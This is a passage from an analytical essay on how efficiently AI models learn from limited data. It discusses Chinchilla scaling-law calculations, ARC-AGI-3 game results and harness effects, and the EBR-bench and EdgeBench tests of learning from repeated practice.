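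The objection is sound if the question is whether the brain has a better learning algorithm, because nobody can rehearse millions of games in an evening. One comment under the essay suggests that the brain runs fast simulations below awareness, which would give people comparable practice, but Byrnes finds this implausible and nobody in the discussion offers evidence for it. If the question is whether a machine could learn a job from the few real examples available, only the real examples should count, since imagined practice requires nothing more than computation. The biologist with a few hundred slides, for example, wouldn't mind how often a model reviewed them.

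An office is hard to model in practice because, unlike a game, it has no fixed set of rules to learn. The essay concedes that nobody has built a learned model of the world broad enough for a language model to practise in. AI companies have mostly kept to tasks such as programming, where practising in the real environment costs little.

### Whether a larger model would need less data

According to the essay, the human brain has about 150 trillion connections, some 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of the largest models of 2026. Treating a connection as equal to a parameter is a guess, but larger models do learn more from the same text, and researchers have measured how much more.

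Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models in 2022 and fitted a formula to the results, now usually called the Chinchilla law after one of their models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph, found that the original fit had gone wrong and obtained

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658.

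*L* is the pretraining loss, measured here in natural logarithms rather than bits, and *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data increases.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
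|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| 150 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.90 |
| 150 trillion | 100 million | 0.01 | 2.47 | 4.29 |
| Unlimited | 100 million | 0 | 2.47 | 4.29 |

With 100 million tokens, the data term alone keeps the loss at 4.29 or above, whatever the size of the model. A loss of 4.29 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among about 73 equally likely next tokens (*e*^4.29 ≈ 73). For the model in the first row, the equivalent choice is among about 7 tokens.

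The 70-billion-parameter model needed 1.4 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 1.97. By the formula, a model of unlimited size would need about 190 billion. Even an infinitely large brain would therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of only about seven, while the gap between people and models is a factor of more than 100,000.

This calculation goes far beyond the evidence for the law. The models used to fit it had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so 100 million tokens is a fiftieth of the smallest training set. The fit was also poor for the few models that had very little text for their size, and Besiroglu and colleagues left those out. The original constants, from the same experiments, put the floor at 3.85 instead of 4.29. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, finds that the Chinchilla form's errors are three to seven times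 as large far outside the fitted range as within it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out that classical laws of this kind assume an endless supply of fresh text, so they don't cover a learner who reads the same text many times.

Loss is also an odd standard for comparing models with people, because language models of 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token, according to the essay. A 12-year-old who has heard 100 million words might well have a loss higher than 4.29. The floor shows that a model trained on as many words as a child hears can't match today's models just by getting larger, but it doesn't show that the model can't match the child.

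Driving may be a case where size matters more. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, and the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many connections. In the essay's view, this limit explains much of the need for billions of miles of data, particularly since Tesla and Waymo already train their systems inside learned simulations. This explanation is plausible, but the Chinchilla law covers text, and the essay includes no similar measurements for driving.

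### Getting more from the same text

One experiment came close to the floor and then went below it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computation. The formula gives a floor of 3.73 for that amount of text, and their best loss with standard methods was 3.75. The agreement is partly luck, since their text and their way of dividing it into tokens differed from those behind the formula. Larger models and more passes over the text eventually raised the loss, because the models began to memorise the text.

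They then increased weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting for large models was about 30 times the usual one. With this setting, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, because each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text.

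They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That loss is a limit for infinitely many infinitely large models, but the best set they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. They also had eight models of 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a single model of the same size on it together with the original. That model kept 83% of the improvement.

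The same approach helped a model that had already finished pretraining. Kim and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, with eight models averaged together, and reached 40.6% on three mathematics tests. Ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens reached 39.2%. Part of this gain came from better settings than those in the reference method.

In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), Q Labs used a set of models with 18 billion parameters in total, which learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion. That is 180 parameters for each token, while the Chinchilla law recommends about one parameter for every 20 tokens when computation is scarce. The essay argues that evolution faced an extreme form of the same trade-off, because a lifetime limits how much an animal can experience but not how many connections it can grow.

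Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses information in the relations between documents. The method finds pairs of documents on similar subjects and trains a model to write the second of each pair from the first. Doing this well requires the model to infer what the two documents have in common. The trained model then produces new documents for pretraining. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters reportedly gained up to about 60% of what they would have gained from 20 times as much original text.

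All these methods use more computation to make better use of data, as the essay predicts. The essay also cites a method that seemed to save both data and computation. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on moving patterns before training them on any language. Each pattern was a grid of 144 cells that changed from step to step according to a randomly generated rule. Every sequence had its own rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier grids, which is a pure form of in-context learning.

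After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that corresponds to their loss). The patterns helped more than ordinary web text did in the same role, even when the models got ten times as many tokens of web text. Lee and colleagues took the fact that the gain persisted as a sign that it was not an accident of the models' starting weights.

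Stern and colleagues repeated one of the experiments and found that training on patterns before language gave a 5.4% improvement. They then reduced the size of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training. This change alone improved the model trained without patterns by 9.0%, and the advantage of the patterns disappeared. In later tests with a fixed budget of computation, rereading the same 100 million tokens of real text gave a lower loss than spending any of the budget on patterns or other artificial data. The models also began to lose what they had learned from the patterns as soon as training switched to language.

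When the artificial data was added to the usual training, a small benefit remained with 50 or 100 million tokens of language text, about as much as a child hears, but it disappeared at a billion tokens. The essay's only example of a method that saved both data and computation is therefore now another example of extra computation making up for a shortage of text.

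## Results in unfamiliar puzzles and games

Comparing what a child hears with what a model reads requires deciding how to count a lifetime of experience. This is less of a problem in tests that need very little knowledge, because people and models start on more equal terms. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small video games without instructions. Leading models scored under 1% on the games in March 2026 and close to 100% by September.

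### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the first pair of an invented example with three rows and three columns, a red square in the top left corner ends up in the bottom left. The square might have moved down two places, the whole grid might have flipped top to bottom, or the square might have fallen to the bottom row. In the second pair, a blue square goes from the right of the middle row to the right of the bottom row. It moved only one place, and flipping the grid would have left it where it was, so of these three rules only falling fits both pairs.

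The test grid has a green square at the top of the middle column and a grey one at the bottom. The green square should fall to the middle row, where it lands on the grey one. Neither pair showed one square landing on another, so the solver has to assume that solid things don't pass through each other. Chollet allows the puzzles to require assumptions of this sort, which he calls "core knowledge".

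A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. The first grid above would be "2 0 0", "0 0 0", "0 0 0", and the model has to recover the columns from the text. Real puzzles have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

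GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. At the end of that year, o3, which had been trained on the public practice puzzles, reached 75.7%, according to Chollet, quoted by Willison. Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

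### Games without rules or a stated goal

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five action keys and an undo key, and can also click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

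The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers, which removed some of the clues that helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

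ARC Prize measures learning by counting actions. For each level, with *h* the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the system took,

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)².

If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. Because the ratio of actions is squared, a system can score very low despite some real learning. A system that solved every level with three times as many actions as people would score only 11%.

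ARC Prize set the human baseline by inviting members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, with no practice or instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the resulting dataset, which covers 458 people and 135 games.

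ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish all of them. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on that level, so a system that matches the baseline does better than the average tester.

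### From under 1% to nearly 100%

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best official scores for March and July. The September figures come from ARC Prize and the December ones from Faisal. ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every model and passes on only the notes the model writes for itself. The other, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts the history when it gets long.

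| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the spring, the low scores seemed to reflect a failure of reasoning. The Decoder reports in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that ARC Prize found three systematic kinds of error in 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But OpenAI examined the harness because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games.

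The harness had two problems. First, it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even with a single character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 frames.

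OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that compacts old history instead of cutting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The weights were the same, so the whole improvement came from what stayed in the context. Scores in the spring and early summer were therefore low partly because in-context learning was tested with much of the context missing.

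ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The harness fairly tests whether a model writes down the right information, which matters in any job too long for one context. It is a worse test of how quickly a model learns a game, because it erases the model's thoughts after each move. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier thoughts.

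Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize tested it at six settings that control how long it reasons before acting. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with Provider Adapter, where the lowest score came with extended reasoning switched off. Oddly, with the standard harness the model scored 35.2% without extended reasoning but only 17.5% with a little of it. This is probably because, without private reasoning, the model does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

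### How Astra plays and what it costs

In a run with Provider Adapter and the longest reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it learns. In one game it numbered the moving parts by colour and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In others it recorded its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it run code, and it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added the rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on screen.

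This is a different kind of in-context learning from the regression and copying that researchers have traced in small networks. The model tests explicit written rules, which can be far more complicated than the slope of a line. This fits poorly with Chollet's claim that in-context learning consists of fetching a memorised program, unless that program is something as general as "guess a rule and test it".

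The score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the set, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. That is $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. The scoring doesn't account for this difference. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a player can take fewer actions by using a lot of computation on each move.

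### Harnesses that supply a method

Other teams have done more than preserve the model's memory. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened, and use it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the official test. The comparison somewhat favors Schema, because the team used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games with scores below 80 and kept the better result.

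Chollet's objection that the intelligence is in the software applies more strongly here than to Astra's result. Schema's designers came up with the idea of writing and testing a simulation, although the model had to work out what to write. Such software can also fail to help on some games. The designers of an earlier harness from Duke University had access to only three of the public games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but the model scored 0% on a fifth with or without it.

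### Open models without an internet connection

ARC Prize also runs a contest for open-source systems on games it has not released. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes one entry, says that each system must use freely available weights and run on a single graphics chip for up to nine hours without network access. Entrants therefore can't call a large commercial model, and the chip's speed and memory limit how much an agent can write and how much history it can keep. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, though the $700,000 prize for beating the test remains unclaimed.

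*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the contest entry most relevant to in-context learning. The entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on the contest hardware. An agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, guesses it has ruled out and useful scripts in files, which it can still read after its context window fills up and it starts a new one. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, and a related system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2.

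A mid-sized open model on one chip can learn most of these games from its context and its own files. This is some of the better evidence that written notes can replace weight updates, at least for a few hours. But preparation before the contest may have helped. Frieder's team recorded the agents' attempts for use in further training, and one of the submissions it selected in each contest used weights that had gone through reinforcement learning. Those weights were already familiar with the type of task and the software, though not with the games themselves. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices together, so the scores don't show what the original model could have done with context alone.

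### Small networks trained from scratch

A model can score respectably on the grid puzzles without broad pretraining or in-context learning. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the independent researcher mvakde describes a small transformer trained from random weights for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public puzzles, compared with GPT-4o's 5% on a different set. All the computation, including training, cost 67 cents. The model solved 7% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-2.

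The network learned from about a thousand puzzles. Its training data included the example pairs of the puzzles it would later have to solve, but not their answers. Each puzzle had its own vector of numbers, which gradient descent adjusted along with the shared weights. The weights could then store ways of changing a grid that many puzzles use, while each vector specified what its puzzle required. The network learned entirely through changes to these weights and vectors, whereas a language model learns from a prompt without changing its weights.

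Some people called this training on the test, but mvakde correctly replies that the answers stayed hidden and that a solver is supposed to learn from the examples. A better objection, which mvakde partly accepts, is that a person sees one puzzle at a time, while the network trained on all of them together. When mvakde trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%. More than half of the original score therefore depended on training on other puzzles, so even this experiment includes a small version of pretraining.

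Its designer also built a prior into it. The network receives each cell's position in the grid, and when mvakde gave it only the position in one long line of cells, the score dropped to 24%. Training on recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of the puzzles also builds in the assumption that such changes rarely affect the rule. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, shows how far built-in assumptions can go without a neural network. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles at $0.000035 each.

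Other small networks have had similar results. CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle with no pretraining, and solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. The model collection *arc tiny transformer models* includes a network of 50 million parameters that solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 public puzzles with its weights fixed. After further training on the test puzzles' examples, it solved 47.75%, although it also chose its answers from 128 candidates. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026.

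These networks are good evidence that changing the weights can be a very sample-efficient way to learn if the prior suits the task. They are much weaker evidence for a rival route to general competence, because they can only solve grid puzzles. A language model that solves the same puzzles can also do unrelated tasks, such as reading a contract, and its design isn't specific to grids.

### Training aimed at the format

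A developer can prepare a model for puzzles it has never seen by training it on millions that resemble them. The developer has a model invent new puzzles and try to solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize thinks something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether deliberately or not. Its prompt for testing Gemini 3 Deep Think didn't mention the test's name or any colours, but the model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits.

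mvakde makes a more sweeping version of the argument. Reasoning models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly at first on ARC-AGI-2, and base models without the later training still solve under 10% of it. mvakde concludes that language models have learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general, and that their progress depends on how much similar data they trained on. The first drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC-AGI-2 takes people ten times as long. The difference between base and reasoning models does show that something in post-training matters a great deal, but this could be practice in reasoning at length rather than practice on ARC.

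ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. Only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 hidden ones are harder and deliberately different. But Astra's result came six months after the launch, which is long enough for a company to generate thousands of games in the same format. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. If it did, Astra would still have had to work out each hidden game's rules, but it would have been prepared for the kind of rules they used. The human testers had no such preparation, although many had presumably played other video games.

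Results outside the format would help settle this. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. This is some evidence of wider ability, but the game is a sequel, and the web has a lot of advice about the original. A more convincing test would give a model and some people a game with an unfamiliar interface and unfamiliar rules, before any AI developer knew what the interface looked like.

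### Closed and predictable games

The games are also easier to learn from than most work. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one try can be enough to find out what a button does. When chance plays a part, a learner needs many more observations. For example, it takes about a hundred trials to tell a 60% probability from a 50% one, because only then is the difference as large as two standard errors. The biologist's slides are more like the case involving chance, since two cells of the same type never look exactly alike. A player can also tell when a level is finished, whereas an assistant in the laboratory may not find out for weeks that a classification was wrong.

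ARC Prize acknowledges that its test "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world" and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require systems to come up with new ideas, according to Faisal.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is also short, and official testing gives no credit for using what was learned in earlier games to do better in later ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) arranges ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 games into a long sequence to test whether an agent benefits from what it has stored. The researchers ran the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro in an existing agent harness, once with its stored notes and once with the notes wiped. The notes produced no measurable saving on either the puzzles or the games, even when the researchers asked the agent to store what it had learned.

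## Whether models improve with repeated practice

Most people can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but playing well takes them years. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 games, in which GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester, test something like learning the rules. A job is more like learning to play well. A new employee usually knows what the work involves within a few weeks, then slowly gets better at it by doing similar things hundreds of times. A model could be very good at the first kind of learning and poor at the second, so the second needs its own tests.

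### The same board game thirty times

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) presents one such test, EBR-bench. An AI agent repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it needs little spatial reasoning, which many models are bad at. The part Epoch AI uses, the first five days of a campaign, takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

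The agents played those five days either 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and the map, and Epoch AI encouraged them to keep notes and learn from their mistakes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted towards the score, so an agent that played 30 times had 24 practice runs.

The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert player had achieved. Epoch AI still thinks the models did better than many newcomers would. It guesses that a newcomer would complete between 0 and 8 objectives in a first game, mostly towards the lower end. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, but only because they started higher.

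The models' main tactical weakness was a form of damage that the game calls fatigue. It removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player loses time as well as cards. Epoch AI's figures fit a deck of 24 cards that also loses one card a round for other reasons, presumably the normal draw:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round).

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
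|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |

The two models therefore had about half as much time as the expert to complete objectives. The expert uses some cards each round to deal with hostile creatures and obstacles before going after an objective, while the models often rushed ahead and took the damage. An agent could describe the expert's approach in one sentence of its notes, but applying it is harder because the agent still has to judge every round which threats are worth the cards.

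The agents also experimented very little. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck by choosing one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 broad types. The best deck may allow twice as high a score as the worst. An agent could have tried most of the types once in its 24 practice games, but each model used its most-used type in between 50% and 100% of them. If anything, newer models experimented less. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended some of its last practice games as fast as it could, to get to the games that counted.

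To test whether the models could use good advice, Epoch AI gave them a guide containing all the strategy and tactics that one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI called this modest, given that the guide was close to an answer key. It later added a correction saying that the improvement was larger with a better guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow in the game. The small effect in July was therefore partly due to the first guide. But following a list of steps mostly shows that a model can carry out instructions, whereas learning from practice requires discovering the steps first.

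Epoch AI concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". It warned that the systems might play better with a different setup, although a few informal trials with code execution and with the programming tools Claude Code and Codex had not helped.

### Telling a high start from improvement

A model's final score depends on how well it plays at the start and how much it improves. Suppose three models play a game with 21 objectives. Each completes one run of two playthroughs and a separate run of ten.

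| Model | Score with 2 playthroughs | Score with 10 playthroughs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| C | 19 | 21 | 2 |

Ranking by final score would put B last, although it improved the most. Ranking by gain is also flawed, because C started so close to the maximum that it could gain at most 2. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible gives 6/16, or 38%, for B and 100% for C. This measure is imperfect too, since the last few objectives may be much harder than the rest.

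Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a measure of this kind, which Epoch AI adopted in late July. A model's topline score is the better of its last two playthroughs. Its learning score is its topline in a run of ten playthroughs minus its topline in a separate run of only two, in which Epoch AI tells it to score as high as possible immediately. Comparing the first and last playthroughs of one long run would be less fair, because an agent may sensibly use the early playthroughs, which don't count, to explore, and this would exaggerate its improvement.

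The measure misses anything a model learns in its first game. An agent that scored 6 in its first game and 15 in every later one would have learned quickly, but its learning score would be zero because it would reach 15 in both the short run and the long one. A flat curve over thirty games could also mean that a model did all its learning at the start, but these models levelled off so far below the expert that they clearly had a lot left to learn.

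Chance can also look like learning. Suppose a model's topline typically varies by 3 objectives from run to run (the standard deviation). With five runs of each length, the standard error of the gain is

3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.9.

A gain of 2 objectives would then quite likely be luck, unlike a gain of 5. Epoch AI initially ran each setting ten times, but cut this to five in September because it had more settings to test.

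### From no improvement to some

Epoch AI changed the test several times between July and the end of 2026, and the models changed too. Scores depended on when the harness compacted the context, which affects how much a model remembers of past games. When compaction came at 250,000 tokens rather than close to the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

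An outside auditor, Generality Labs, praised EBR-bench as a game but thought it was weaker as a test of continual learning. It found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy, and suggested requiring the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping good notes without a reminder is part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict how a model will do as an employee with little supervision, but it means a bad result doesn't rule out learning in a better-designed harness.

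Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play under nearly the same conditions as the agents, through a text interface on the same game engine. Two dropped out. The other 13 had varying experience with the game, and the best of them completed all 21 objectives.

GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October. It used one overpowered card to avoid much of the usual work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player had used the card in the same way. Earlier models had also played it, but none had made full use of it.

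Epoch AI removed the card from the game in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the ability to find a single trick. Finding a trick that other players overlooked is surely a kind of learning, or at least of insight, but a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra discovered the card's power through practice or recognised it when it read the text. Several other leading models did about as well without the card as with it, so Epoch AI thinks the older scores remain comparable.

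Models began to improve with practice that autumn. At the July audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, although only in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained between 2 and 3. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou later named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou apparently does not count the Opus result, perhaps because it came from a single setting.

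So the July headline no longer holds. This matters for the argument over frozen weights because the agents could carry only their notes and context summaries from one game to the next. Sutton and Javed would not have predicted that a model could get much better at a hard game this way. Epoch AI attributes the change to better notes, since it saw that more capable models wrote better notes and gained more from practice.

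The comparison with people is looser than the title of Ou's article suggests. A person can be a beginner only once, so Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between a player's first two games and last two. It admits that this may exaggerate human gains, because the players knew that their early games didn't count, although according to the records they tried hard from the start. But some players already knew the game and had less room to improve, which lowers the average human gain. Both effects are hard to estimate from only 13 people, who were drawn from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators.

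Ten playthroughs also give a model little practice. Epoch AI ran some tests with 18 but stopped in September because the extra games cost a lot and had made little difference. It had not yet tested the Gemini 4 models, so it is unclear whether a model that improves over ten games would keep improving over fifty, as a keen human player might.

Improvement from one model to the next is easy to mistake for improvement by a single model with practice. Ou and Simon Chen reported in October that leading models, which months earlier could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire, were winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Those figures compare newer models with older ones, so they don't show that any one model gets better by playing the game.

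### EdgeBench and learning over twelve hours

ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's Chinese parent company, published a more optimistic study of learning from experience, *EdgeBench*, in the same month as EBR-bench. Patel would accept its starting claim that much of the knowledge practical work requires does not appear in training data, and that people acquire it through trial and error. In the test, an agent tries a solution, observes the result, analyses it together with what happened before, and uses what it has found to improve the next attempt. It repeats this loop for 12 hours (Doubao, 2026).

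EdgeBench has 134 such tasks, of which ByteDance has released 51. In one, the agent writes a compiler for a new programming language using only the language's specification documents. In another, it adjusts a financial trading engine to handle as many orders as possible. In a third, it rewrites part of a video-processing library in a different language. It starts with a version that already gives correct results and has to make it faster.

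Averaged over many tasks, the scores followed what the researchers call a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. In its simplest form, with a maximum score of 1,

score = 1 / (1 + (τ / *t*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time spent, τ is the time needed to reach half the maximum, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The table shows two invented models with *k* = 1.

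| Hours | Score if τ = 4 hours | Score if τ = 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 67% |
| 8 | 67% | 80% |
| 12 | 75% | 86% |

The slower model gains 30 percentage points between its first hour and its fourth, then 25 in the next eight hours. Each doubling of time moves it one step along the same curve, so later gains take longer. Going from 75% to 86% would take another twelve hours.

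The researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of steps, some of which become possible only after others. Progress speeds up at first because each early discovery opens up several new steps, then slows down as fewer steps are left to find.

They also found that learning speed has doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025. A model that learns twice as fast as another presumably reaches any given score in half the time, as in the example of the models with τ = 2 hours and τ = 4 hours. At this rate, learning speed would increase 16-fold in a year, but the evidence covered only about three doublings, less than a year, when ByteDance published it.

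The faster model in the table is already 13 points ahead after one hour. A model that simply knew more about compilers would have the same advantage, since it would write a better first version and waste less time on bad ideas. The doubling may therefore reflect both better learning and a higher starting level. Epoch AI uses two separate runs to try to distinguish these effects.

Nor does the shape of the curve prove that an agent learns anything. Imagine an agent with no memory at all, which keeps trying unrelated ideas until one works. If it succeeds at an average rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it has solved the task by time *t* is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). Hard tasks have a low λ and easy ones a high λ. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/τ, the average over all tasks is

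1 − τ / (τ + *t*) = 1 / (1 + τ / *t*),

which is exactly the log-sigmoid curve with *k* = 1. Blind search over tasks of varying difficulty can produce the same curve as a learner that builds on each discovery.

Better evidence comes from the team's comparison of one continuous run with several independent attempts. Agents did better in the continuous run. An agent without memory would gain nothing from continuity, so these agents were using what had happened earlier. They also retained more with a longer context. In the cases the researchers examined in detail, a long series of failed trials sometimes led to a few lasting improvements.

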